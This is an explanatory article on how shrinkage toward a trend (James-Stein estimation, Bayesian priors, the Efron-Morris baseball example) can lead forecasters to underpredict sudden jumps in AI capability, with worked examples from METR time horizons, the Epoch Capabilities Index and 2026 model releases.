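# Shrinkage toward trend and the underprediction of sudden jumps in AI capability

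## What is being forecast, and what counts as a jump

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at some later date. Most forecasters start from a stable baseline, which may be a trend line through past results, a known relationship between computing power and performance, or a belief that next year will look much like this one. They pull their estimates toward this baseline and discount any single result that departs from it. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it usually makes forecasts more accurate on average. But it may also make them too low when a new system is far more capable than the baseline implied. For dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon, such an underestimate can mean that safeguards arrive after the system does.

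To test whether forecasts underpredict sudden jumps in AI capability, we first need to establish what is being forecast. Most forecasts concern a test score, the length of task an AI can complete, or the date or probability of reaching a level of capability that counts as dangerous.

### Scores, time horizons and danger thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%, so a benchmark distinguishes between models only when they score in the middle. A benchmark is saturated when models score too close to the maximum to be told apart, and Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. A forecast benchmark score therefore has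 a ceiling, and its curve may flatten near 100% even if AI progress hasn't slowed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks, 41 in one recent version, into one capability score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a large α means that scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. Because many models have results on several of the same benchmarks, one calculation can estimate all these numbers together. The calculation uses no release dates, yet the estimated capability of the leading models rises in roughly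 a straight line over time, which makes it tempting to extend the line.

The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models and changes in the pace of improvement are meaningful. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score and still be very capable in its own field. A gain confined to hacking could therefore barely change the ECI, though Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber capabilities.

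A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pays professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the chance of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work. On computer tasks that depend on vision, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

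These figures are also rough. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also noted, in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The pace of growth is more certain than any single value. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This makes sudden gains harder to identify, since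 a claim that one model has leapt ahead is a claim about a single value.

A safety framework is a set of rules that ties precautions to AI capabilities, and a danger threshold is the capability level at which those rules require stronger safeguards. The forecaster predicts when AI will cross the threshold, or the probability that it will do so by a given date. Some thresholds themselves include a forecast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in the policy of the AI developer Anthropic, which the company meets if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. More often, the forecaster has to predict a score and then judge what that score means for danger, and can make a mistake at either step.

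### What forecasts lean on

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a line or curve fitted to past data. Parents do this when their child has grown six centimetres in each of the last three years and they predict six more for the next. A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before seeing the evidence at hand. Before measuring, the parents know that a child very rarely grows fifteen centimetres in a year. Shrinkage means moving an estimate away from the raw evidence and toward a reference value such as a group average, a trend or a prior. If the tape shows fifteen centimetres of growth, the parents suspect a measurement error and settle on a lower figure. Statisticians have a formula for how far to move the estimate, based on how unreliable the tape is and how much children's growth really varies.

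The reference value matters as much as the strength of the pull toward it. Some forecasters lean toward no change. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years, which *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) places close to this view. Erdil considers the figure reasonable for a technology that amounts to better versions of today's language models, but says it leaves out everything that present systems cannot do. A forecast of no change can be wrong even without a sudden jump. If a capability index rises steadily by one point a month, the forecast is 12 points too low after a year.

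A forecaster who relies on the long-run trend errs only when the pace changes, and the error is as large as the change. Only this reliance on the long-run trend is shrinkage toward trend in the strict sense. The trend itself depends on which years are used to fit it. METR's early data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months, with signs of a switch to every four months in 2024. Over one year, the slower pace multiplies the time horizon by 3.3 and the faster pace multiplies it by 8, so two forecasters who both follow the trend can differ by more than a factor of two.

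Other forecasters expect progress to level off. Their forecasts fall below the trend by a margin that widens with time. If progress does slow, they will be right and forecasts that extend the trend will be too high. But it is hard to estimate where progress would level off, because the early part of a levelling-off curve looks just like unchecked growth, and small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. METR declines to fit such a curve to its time horizons for this reason, and because it has seen no sign of slowing.

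A forecast that came in too low is not by itself evidence against trend-following, since the forecaster may have expected a plateau or no change. Erdil argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but a poor one for tasks it cannot do at all. When every model so far has scored zero on a dangerous task, the trend line is flat, so following the trend and predicting no change give the same forecast.

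### Measuring a jump

A jump is a gain much larger than the trend fitted beforehand implied. Its size, in months of progress at the earlier pace, is the new result minus the trend's value for that date, divided by the earlier monthly gain. If the trend's value was 112, the model scored 118, and the earlier pace was one point a month, the jump is six months. Time horizons grow by doubling, so the size of a jump is calculated from the number of doublings above trend. A model measured at 16 hours when the trend's value was 4 is two doublings ahead, or twelve months if each doubling used to take six.

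A jump has to be measured from the trend line, not from the previous model, because after a long gap between releases even an on-trend model will score well above the one before it. The line also has to be drawn before the result is known, because fitting it to data that includes the new point will shrink the jump or remove it.

Counting in months removes the arbitrary units of an index, but measurement error and an uneven difficulty scale remain problems. METR's usual error bars are about a factor of two in each direction. That is one doubling, or six or seven months of progress at the long-run pace, so a single time-horizon result half a year above the line may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a machine.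 They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and would count as equal jumps.

### Three kinds of sudden gain

A level shift is a one-time step up, after which progress continues at the old pace, while a slope change is a lasting change in that pace. The two look the same when the first surprising result arrives. For example, an invented index starts at 100 in month 0 and gains one point a month through month 9. In month 12, a new model scores 118.

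| Month | Old trend | Level shift of 6 points | Pace triples after month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 12 | 112 | 118 | 118 |
| 15 | 115 | 121 | 127 |
| 18 | 118 | 124 | 136 |
| 24 | 124 | 130 | 154 |

Both explanations fit the month-12 result exactly, but by month 24 their predictions differ by 24 points, which is two years of progress at the old pace. A forecaster who stays with the old line will remain 6 points low under one explanation, but will be 30 points low by month 24 and falling further behind under the other. The 118 might also be a fluke, in which case staying with the old line was correct.

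More results eventually show whether the pace of progress has changed. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of the pace with many models and benchmarks, and their method typically needed two to three months of data to detect it. When they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

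Real cases can combine the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, including the ECI, a separate line for reasoning models described the results best, with a one-off step up followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, so the finding may not apply to other abilities.

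Sudden gains can also occur without a jump in the index, when a smooth trend crosses a threshold that matters. METR notes that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. A model that improves steadily from 90% to 97% is still of little use for such work, but one more small improvement can make it worth using. The ECI formula also allows for sudden gains of this kind. If capability grows by one unit a month and a task has a slope α of 1, the success rate on that task rises from 10% to 90% in about four and a half months, while the index climbs at its usual speed. A forecaster could therefore predict the index perfectly and still be surprised by what the model can do.

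### The centre and the tail

So far each forecast has been a point forecast, a single number. A predictive distribution instead assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the distribution's median. The distribution's tail contains the extreme outcomes, which here are unusually large capability gains.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon that METR's software tasks would show by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra set the median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. These three numbers don't determine the rest of the distribution, but if its upper half was lognormal, the usual assumption for a quantity that grows by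 repeated doubling, the chance of passing 100 hours was about 1%. By March, Cotra's best guess was over 100 hours.

A forecast like this can be wrong in its centre or in its tail, and the two errors need different corrections. On the invented index, a forecaster might expect 112 in month 12, with a bell curve around it and a standard deviation (the typical size of a miss) of 2 points. If 118 is a danger threshold, the chance of reaching it is then about 0.1%. Raising the central estimate to 114 increases that chance to 2.3%. Keeping the median at 112 and doubling the standard deviation increases it to 6.7%, about fifty times the original chance.

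If forecasters systematically underpredict AI capability, their central estimates may be too low, their upper tails too thin, or both. A long record of forecasts can distinguish these cases, but a single surprising model can't. If the central estimates are sound, about half of all outcomes should land above the median. If the upper tails are sound, about one outcome in ten should land above the 90th percentile, and one in a hundred above the 99th. A forecaster's medians can be well calibrated for years even while far too many outcomes land above the 99th percentile.

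## Why shrinkage lowers average error and misses extreme cases

In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved that anyone estimating three or more quantities from noisy measurements can lower the expected total error by shrinking the measurements toward a reference value, whatever the true values are. But the result applies only to the total, and shrinkage can increase the error on a single unusual case.

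### The James-Stein estimator

Suppose we want to estimate k unknown quantities, such as the abilities of k athletes. We measure each true value θ once, and the measurement X equals θ plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If we use X as the estimate of θ, the expected squared error is 1 per quantity, or k in total.

The James-Stein estimator replaces each measurement X with

m + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (X − m)

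Here m is a reference value chosen in advance, and S is the sum of (X − m)² over all k measurements. The factor 1 − (k − 2)/S is the fraction of its distance from m that each measurement keeps. If k is 10 and S is 16, every measurement moves halfway toward m. If the measurements are more spread out and S is 80, they move only a tenth of the way. The expected total squared error is always below k, and if m equals every true value, it is 2.

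The statisticians Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, show that the formula arises naturally from Bayesian reasoning. Assume that the true values follow a bell curve around m with variance τ². This is the prior. Combining it with a measurement gives the posterior distribution, which contains the probabilities we should hold after seeing X. Its average, the posterior mean, is

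m + (1 − 1/(1 + τ²)) × (X − m)

If τ² is 1, real differences and noise contribute equally to the spread of the measurements. When a measurement is 3 units above m, half of that distance is noise on average, so the best estimate is 1.5 units above m. If τ² is 9, real differences contribute nine times as much as noise, and the best estimate is nine-tenths of the distance from m to the measurement, or 2.7 units above m.

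We rarely know τ², but we can estimate it. The measurements vary around m with variance 1 + τ², so a large S suggests large real differences. On average, (k − 2)/S equals 1/(1 + τ²), and replacing 1/(1 + τ²) with (k − 2)/S in the posterior mean gives the James-Stein estimator. Not knowing τ² adds little error. For ten quantities and a τ² of 1, the formulas in a textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, give an expected total error of 10 for the raw measurements, 5 for the posterior mean with τ² known, and 6 for James-Stein.

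Noisier measurements should be shrunk further, so a surprising result from a precise test should move much less than the same result from a rough one. Efron and Morris applied an extended version of the method to infections with the toxoplasmosis parasite in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest reading had 29% more infections than expected, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and its estimate fell to 3.5% above expectation. The city with the second-highest reading was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell to 19%.

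### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris also tried the estimator on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. They used each player's batting average (the share of his official at-bats that ended in a hit) over his first 45 at-bats to predict his average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected the method to work poorly for an extreme case.

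They first rescaled the averages so that the noise had a variance of about 1 for every player. They used the group's own mean as the reference value, which changes k − 2 in the formula to k − 3. With these data, the formula moved each estimate to 21% of its original distance from the mean. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

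Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He started the season batting .400, the estimator lowered that to .290, and he then hit .346. The raw figure was .054 too high and the shrunken one .056 too low, so the two errors are almost equal when squared. But if the numbers measured a model's hacking ability, relying on the shrunken estimate would mean missing a warning instead of exaggerating one.

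### The price of being an outlier

Shrinkage can produce a much larger error for an outlier than it did for Clemente. Efron and Morris report that the expected squared error for a single quantity can reach k/4 times that of the raw measurement. A rough calculation shows why. If every true value equals m except one, which lies a distance d away, then S is about k + d², because noise adds about 1 per measurement and the outlier adds d². The estimator moves the outlier toward m by roughly the fraction k/(k + d²) of its distance, so the error is about kd/(k + d²). This error is largest when d² equals k, where it is √k/2 and its square is k/4.

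With 18 quantities, an outlier's expected squared error is largest when it lies about 4.2 noise standard deviations from m. The estimator pulls it halfway back to m, which raises that error from 1 to about 4.5. The expected total squared error still falls from 18 to at most 10.5, because the other 17 estimates improve so much. An outlier further away has a smaller expected error, since it makes S so large that the estimator barely shrinks anything.

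The textbook chapter gives a milder example. Nine of its ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Across 1,000 simulated sets of measurements, James-Stein had a lower average error on all nine ordinary values, and the total error fell from 10.12 to 8.13. But the error on the tenth nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04.

Even if τ² were known, the usual Bayesian estimate would have a high expected error when the true value is far from the prior's mean, as Efron and Morris pointed out in 1971. Their remedy, limited translation, uses the shrunken estimate but limits how far it can move from the raw measurement. For the baseball players, one version set the limit at 0.68 standard deviations of the noise. This cut the maximum expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, while keeping 80 percent of James-Stein's improvement over the raw averages. Clemente's estimate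 became .351, and he went on to hit .346.

But the cap increased the largest actual error in the sample, which was for a player named Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316. James-Stein had raised his estimate to .244, and the cap limited it to .218. On the rescaled data, his error grew from 1.08 to 1.49. The total squared error for all 18 players also rose, from 5.01 to about 5.8, although a looser cap would have reduced it to about 4.5.

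The results of 45 at-bats couldn't show that Clemente's start reflected real skill and Munson's mostly bad luck. Efron and Morris expected the cap on shrinkage to help Clemente because they knew his record from other years. A forecaster who sees one startling AI test score likewise needs other evidence to decide how far to discount it.

### Counting the cases above a cutoff

Shrinkage causes a different problem when someone uses the estimates to count extreme cases. Suppose that 10,000 true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the measurement noise also has variance 1. About 228 of the true values, or 2.3 percent, exceed 2. The posterior mean is half the measurement, so it exceeds 2 only when the measurement exceeds 4, which happens in about 23 cases, or 0.23 percent. Anyone who treats the posterior means as the true values will expect only about a tenth of the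 extreme cases that exist.

The posterior means are too close together because each one leaves out the uncertainty that remains around it. In this example, their variance is 1/2, while the variance of the true values is 1. Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen (2025), in *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport*, use the same two bell curves and note that the astronomer Arthur Eddington warned of this problem in 1940. They also found it in a marketing experiment, where the posterior means suggested that promotional e-mails increased website visits in almost every group of customers, but an estimate of the whole distribution suggested that the e-mails reduced visits in a sizeable share of the groups.

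The full posterior distributions give the right count of extreme cases. After a measurement X, the true value follows a bell curve with mean X/2 and variance 1/2. A case that measures 2 has a 7.9 percent chance of a true value above 2. At a measurement of 3 the chance is 24 percent, and at 4 it is 50 percent. Adding these chances over all 10,000 cases gives an expected total of 228 extreme cases. About 214 of them have posterior means below 2, so anyone who treats the point estimates as outcomes will miss them.

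Some point estimates describe the whole group better. Louis in 1984 and Ghosh in 1992 developed constrained Bayes estimates, which minimise squared error while requiring the estimates to have the same mean and variance as the true values. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (Ginestet, 2011) gives a simple version for bell curves. If the posterior mean keeps a fraction γ of a measurement's distance from the reference value, the constrained estimate keeps √γ. In our example, the fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The table shows the expected results for the 10,000 cases.

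| Estimate | Average squared error | Cases with an estimate above 2 | Of these, truly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurement | 1.00 | 786 | 145 |
| Posterior mean | 0.50 | 23 | 14 |
| Constrained Bayes | 0.59 | 228 | 75 |

Constrained Bayes places the right number of cases above 2, and Jaffe and colleagues prove that its average squared error is never more than twice that of the posterior mean. But two-thirds of the cases it places above 2 don't belong there, and it misses an equal number that do. It is therefore useful for estimating how many dangerous cases exist, but unreliable for identifying them.

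Ginestet points out that matching the mean and variance may also fail to reproduce a lopsided distribution. *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models* (Shen and Louis, 1998) addresses this by estimating the whole distribution. The method first averages the posterior distributions of all the cases, which gives the best estimate of how the true values are spread. It then orders the cases by expected rank and gives each one the value at its rank in the averaged distribution. No set of estimates can be best for the individual values, the ranking and the overall spread at once, so Shen and Louis aim for a good compromise. Ginestet warns that the results rely heavily on the prior. If the prior's tail is too thin, the triple-goal estimates will probably understate the extremes as well.

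Ginestet shows that the best rule for flagging cases depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, we should flag a case when the median of its posterior distribution exceeds the cutoff. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, we should use the 90th percentile instead. In our example, this lowers the measurement that triggers a flag from 4 to about 2.2.

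### Priors that allow for extremes

The prior so far has been a normal distribution (a bell curve). With a normal prior, shrinkage moves every measurement, however extreme, the same fraction of the way toward the reference value. If the reference value is 0 and τ² and the noise variance are both 1, a measurement of 4 becomes 2 and a measurement of 10 becomes 5. But a measurement of 10 should almost never occur if the prior is right, so it is strong evidence that the prior is wrong.

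A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme values more probability. An example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but falls off much more slowly. With a standard Cauchy prior centred on 0, a measurement of 10 gives an estimate of about 9.8. The prior makes a true value near 10 unusual, but normal noise makes an error of that size almost impossible, so the estimate stays near the measurement. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which the correction fades to zero as the measurement grows. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) credits Lindley with a similar finding from 1968.

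Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, applied heavy-tailed priors to the baseball data. They matched the middle halves of the normal and Cauchy priors, so the two differed mainly in their tails. Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .314, and the total squared error for all 18 players fell by 5%. A wider normal prior would not have had the same effect, because it reduces shrinkage for ordinary players as much as for exceptional ones. The table compares three methods for the two highest and two lowest starters.

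| Player | First 45 at-bats | James-Stein | Limited translation (0.68 cap) | Cauchy prior | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .314 | .346 |
| Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .301 | .298 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .238 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .226 | .200 |

The Cauchy prior beats James-Stein for three of the four, and Munson is again the exception. Eighteen players are too few to show which prior is better in general, but a larger study also favored a Cauchy prior. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, studied 167 experiments at Meta. Each experiment had measured the effect of a change and then repeated the measurement on a new sample, so they could check which estimates best predicted the second result. Shrinking every effect by a common rule reduced the average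 error by 12% compared with no shrinkage, while a method based on a Cauchy prior reduced it by 21%. The common rule did worse because it pulled the biggest successes down too far.

Assuming heavy tails does not always improve estimates. In simulations, Mudd and colleagues found that the common rule beat the alternatives when the true effects followed a bell curve, but did worse than no shrinkage when the effects had very heavy tails. The choice therefore depends on how often extreme values occur, and also on how noisy the measurements are. If a measurement can be wildly wrong, for instance because a model saw the test questions during training, an extreme score may well be an error, and even a forecaster with a heavy-tailed prior should discount it.

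### From many quantities to a single trend

Forecasters of AI progress often follow one series, such as the longest time horizon of any model so far. The baseball analogy works best when they are judging a result that already exists. Shrinkage can also move scores toward a line instead of an average. In the textbook chapter's example, the scores measure the kidney function of 157 volunteers. Kidney function declines with age, so the method moves each person's score toward the line's value for that age. Shrinkage toward trend works the same way, with release date in place of age and AI capability in place of kidney function.

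In the earlier example, a model was measured at 16 hours, two doublings above the trend's value of 4. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling, and models' true departures from the trend have about the same standard deviation, the posterior mean keeps half the distance from the trend, which gives 8 hours. If a second, independent test also gives 16 hours, the estimate rises to about 10. These are the best single estimates under the assumptions, but both are far too low if the model's true time horizon is 16 hours.

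The analogy is weaker for a model that doesn't exist yet. There is no measurement to shrink, so the trend becomes the point forecast, and the error comes mainly from changes in AI progress. James and Stein's proof doesn't cover this situation because it assumes fixed true values and independent noise. Those assumptions are reasonable for batters whose ability stays about the same all season, but after a trend's slope changes, forecasts that follow the old line keep missing in the same direction.

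The trade-off behind shrinkage may also be a bad one for AI forecasts. When errors are scored by total squared error, small improvements on 17 players can make up for a large miss on Clemente. But accurate forecasts for a dozen harmless models don't make up for underestimating one that can break into computer networks, so it matters how forecasters score their errors.

Deciding how strongly to shrink is also harder. In baseball, the spread among 18 players showed how much their abilities differed. With a single series, the forecaster has only its past departures from trend. If that past contains no jumps, the estimate of τ² will be small, and the forecaster will dismiss most of the first jump as noise. Forecasters could learn from other benchmarks or technologies, but must then answer the textbook chapter's question, "Which others?" Benchmarks are also less independent than baseball players,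 since one new model can raise the scores on many of them at once. A heavy-tailed prior would reduce the danger of dismissing a real jump, but a history without jumps contains little evidence about how heavy the tail should be. The forecaster has to get that evidence elsewhere or build an explicit chance of a jump into the forecast.

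## How trend lines handled the gains of 2026

A forecaster who follows a single series can also refit the trend line whenever a new result comes in. In 2026 several AI models scored well above their fitted lines in general ability, and especially in hacking. How much those scores should have changed a forecast depends on how quickly a fitted line can respond and how well anyone could measure the gains.

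### How long a fitted line takes to respond

Suppose the invented index had gained one point a month for years before its pace tripled after month 9. Each month a forecaster fits a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total squared distance from the readings. One version uses the last 6 months of readings and another uses the last 24. The table shows each line's slope in points a month and how far its forecast for six months ahead falls below the actual result.

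| Months since the change | Slope, 6-month window | Shortfall | Slope, 24-month window | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 7 | 1.1 | 16 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 24 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The slope moves slowly at first from the old pace to the new one, because the first few readings after the change are only slightly above the old line. If u is the share of the window that lies after the change, the slope has covered about 3u² − 2u³ of the distance. That is only 16% when a quarter of the window lies after the change, and 50% when half does. The 24-month line's forecasts therefore get worse for about half a year before they improve.

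Starting from the latest reading and adding the fitted slope reduces the shortfall. Six months after the change, the 24-month forecast comes within 10 points of the result instead of 16. But any error in the latest reading carries over fully into the forecast.

A short window responds sooner, but random error affects its slope more. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope of the 6-month line has a standard error of 0.38 points a month, against 0.06 for the 24-month line. If the true pace is still one point a month, the 6-month line will show a pace below 0.25 or above 1.75 about one time in twenty.

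The 6-month line also goes wrong after a level shift. Suppose the index jumps by 6 points and then keeps rising by one point a month. Three months later, the 6-month line has a slope of 2.3, and its forecast for six months ahead is 8 points too high. The slope of the 24-month line never exceeds 1.4. So a forecaster who shortens the window to catch slope changes will overreact to level shifts.

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 tested forecasts based on a long window of past data. Ho and colleagues extended a line fitted to the leading models up to the start of September 2024, and found that it slightly underestimated the leading models of the following year. They deliberately chose the worst moment for the cutoff, since the first reasoning models came out that month and every later record-setter was a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI of the leading models rose by about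 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A forecaster who kept the old slope would have fallen about 7 points further behind each year.

Ho and colleagues also looked for the change directly by fitting a line in two pieces, estimating the breakpoint from the data, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The breakpoint was April 2024 and the ratio was 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 they had set for an acceleration.

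### Anthropic's test on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied a version of this test to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the method.

Anthropic first put models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, the exam-design method that the ECI is based on. It used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. A model doesn't need a result on every benchmark, but its score is less certain when it has fewer results. Only a few benchmarks and models connect Anthropic's internal results with the public ones, so its scores are not comparable with the public ECI.

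Next, Anthropic kept only the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and dropped every model that hadn't beaten the ones before it. It fitted a two-piece line to the few remaining points and divided the late slope by the early slope. A ratio of 1 would mean the pace hadn't changed. Anthropic tried the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

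The Forecasting AI Futures blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two ends of this range. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6.

The range is this wide because the late piece is so short. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the late piece covers two models released two months apart. Moving the breakpoint back to Opus 4.5 adds one more model and spreads the same gain over about four and a half months.

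A one-time step would produce much the same pattern. If the old pace never changed but Mythos Preview came out five months ahead of the trend line, fitting the late piece alone would give a ratio of 3.5 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 and about 2.1 with it at Opus 4.5. A high ratio is therefore evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend, but it doesn't show whether the level or the slope changed.

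The "eight months" in the blog post's title counts all the progress between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, including the two months' worth expected from the old trend. It comes from the steepest slope, which implies 8.6 months of progress. The author also read the gain off Anthropic's chart as roughly 8 points, or about six months at the old pace. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, subtracting the two expected months puts Mythos Preview about four to six and a half months ahead of trend.

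As checks, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable. But it also concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method.

The Mythos Preview system card describes a walk-forward check that refitted the whole statistical model at each earlier release date, using only the data available then. The check tested whether every new AI model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. That is a real danger, since the method of Ho and colleagues often raised false alarms on simulated data with no acceleration. The system card gives no figures for this check, so readers can't judge how unusual Mythos Preview was compared with earlier models.

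According to Anthropic, the greatest uncertainty comes from the choice of benchmarks. Few hard ones were available, and most of those in the data were too easy for Mythos Preview. On a benchmark with a slope α of 1, going from 49% to 51% takes 0.08 units of capability. Going from 97% to 99% takes 1.1 units, about fourteen times as much. A couple of lucky answers can therefore greatly raise the estimated capability of a model scoring near 100%. When Anthropic refitted the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, the error bars for Mythos Preview were "quite large".

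Anthropic also says it doesn't know whether the faster pace will continue with later models. It attributes the gains to advances by human researchers, which is one reason it decided that the bend didn't meet its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures considers Mythos Preview a likely outlier. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. According to leaked information the post cites, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of larger models, so a one-time increase in size may explain part of the gain.

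The post also shows how extreme a forecast can be when its slope is based on two models. Its author converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours, assumed for the sake of argument that the horizon would double every month, and got a horizon of more than five working years by the end of 2026. The author didn't think this likely, but a forecaster who relied on the shortest possible window would have had to predict something like it.

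### The ECI by November 2026

Epoch AI fits its current trend to the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's data contain no score for Mythos Preview, so they can't confirm Anthropic's result, but they do cover the models that the public could use.

For several months, those models showed no lasting acceleration. GPT-5.5 Pro came out in late April, 1.6 points above the line, and Claude Fable 5 followed in June, half a point above it. When Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September, no model had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5, while the line had reached about 165. A forecaster who started from the line in April and switched to 28.8 points a year, the lower of the two late slopes in the blog post, would have expected about 171 by September. Anthropic's scale differs from Epoch AI's, but both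 had been rising at about the same rate.

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend line's value of 167.9 for that date, or about five months ahead at the trend's pace. Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method, which moved strong models' scores by about one point on average, so the lead could be closer to four or six months.

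Epoch AI also calculates a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. For 12 November, the interval ran from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored almost exactly at the upper limit, which a new record-setter should exceed about one time in twenty if the trend continues. The point forecast was too low by five months of progress, but the predictive distribution had allowed for a result this high.

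The effect of Fable 5.2's score on later forecasts depends on the period the trend line covers. Adding the model to Epoch AI's 13 models raises the slope from 14.2 to about 15.6 points a year. If the line covers only the records from the preceding twelve months, the slope rises from about 17 to about 21. Both calculations leave out GPT-6 Astra. The two updated slopes differ by more than 5 points a year, which is over four months of progress at the earlier rate of 14.2. Fable 5.2's score qualifies as a jump, but it is only one data point, as Bogaart and colleagues point out.

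### Hacking benchmarks and the Firefox test

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, the Cyber-ECI. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

The leading models had followed a straight line on this index since early 2025. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably above the trend. But the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

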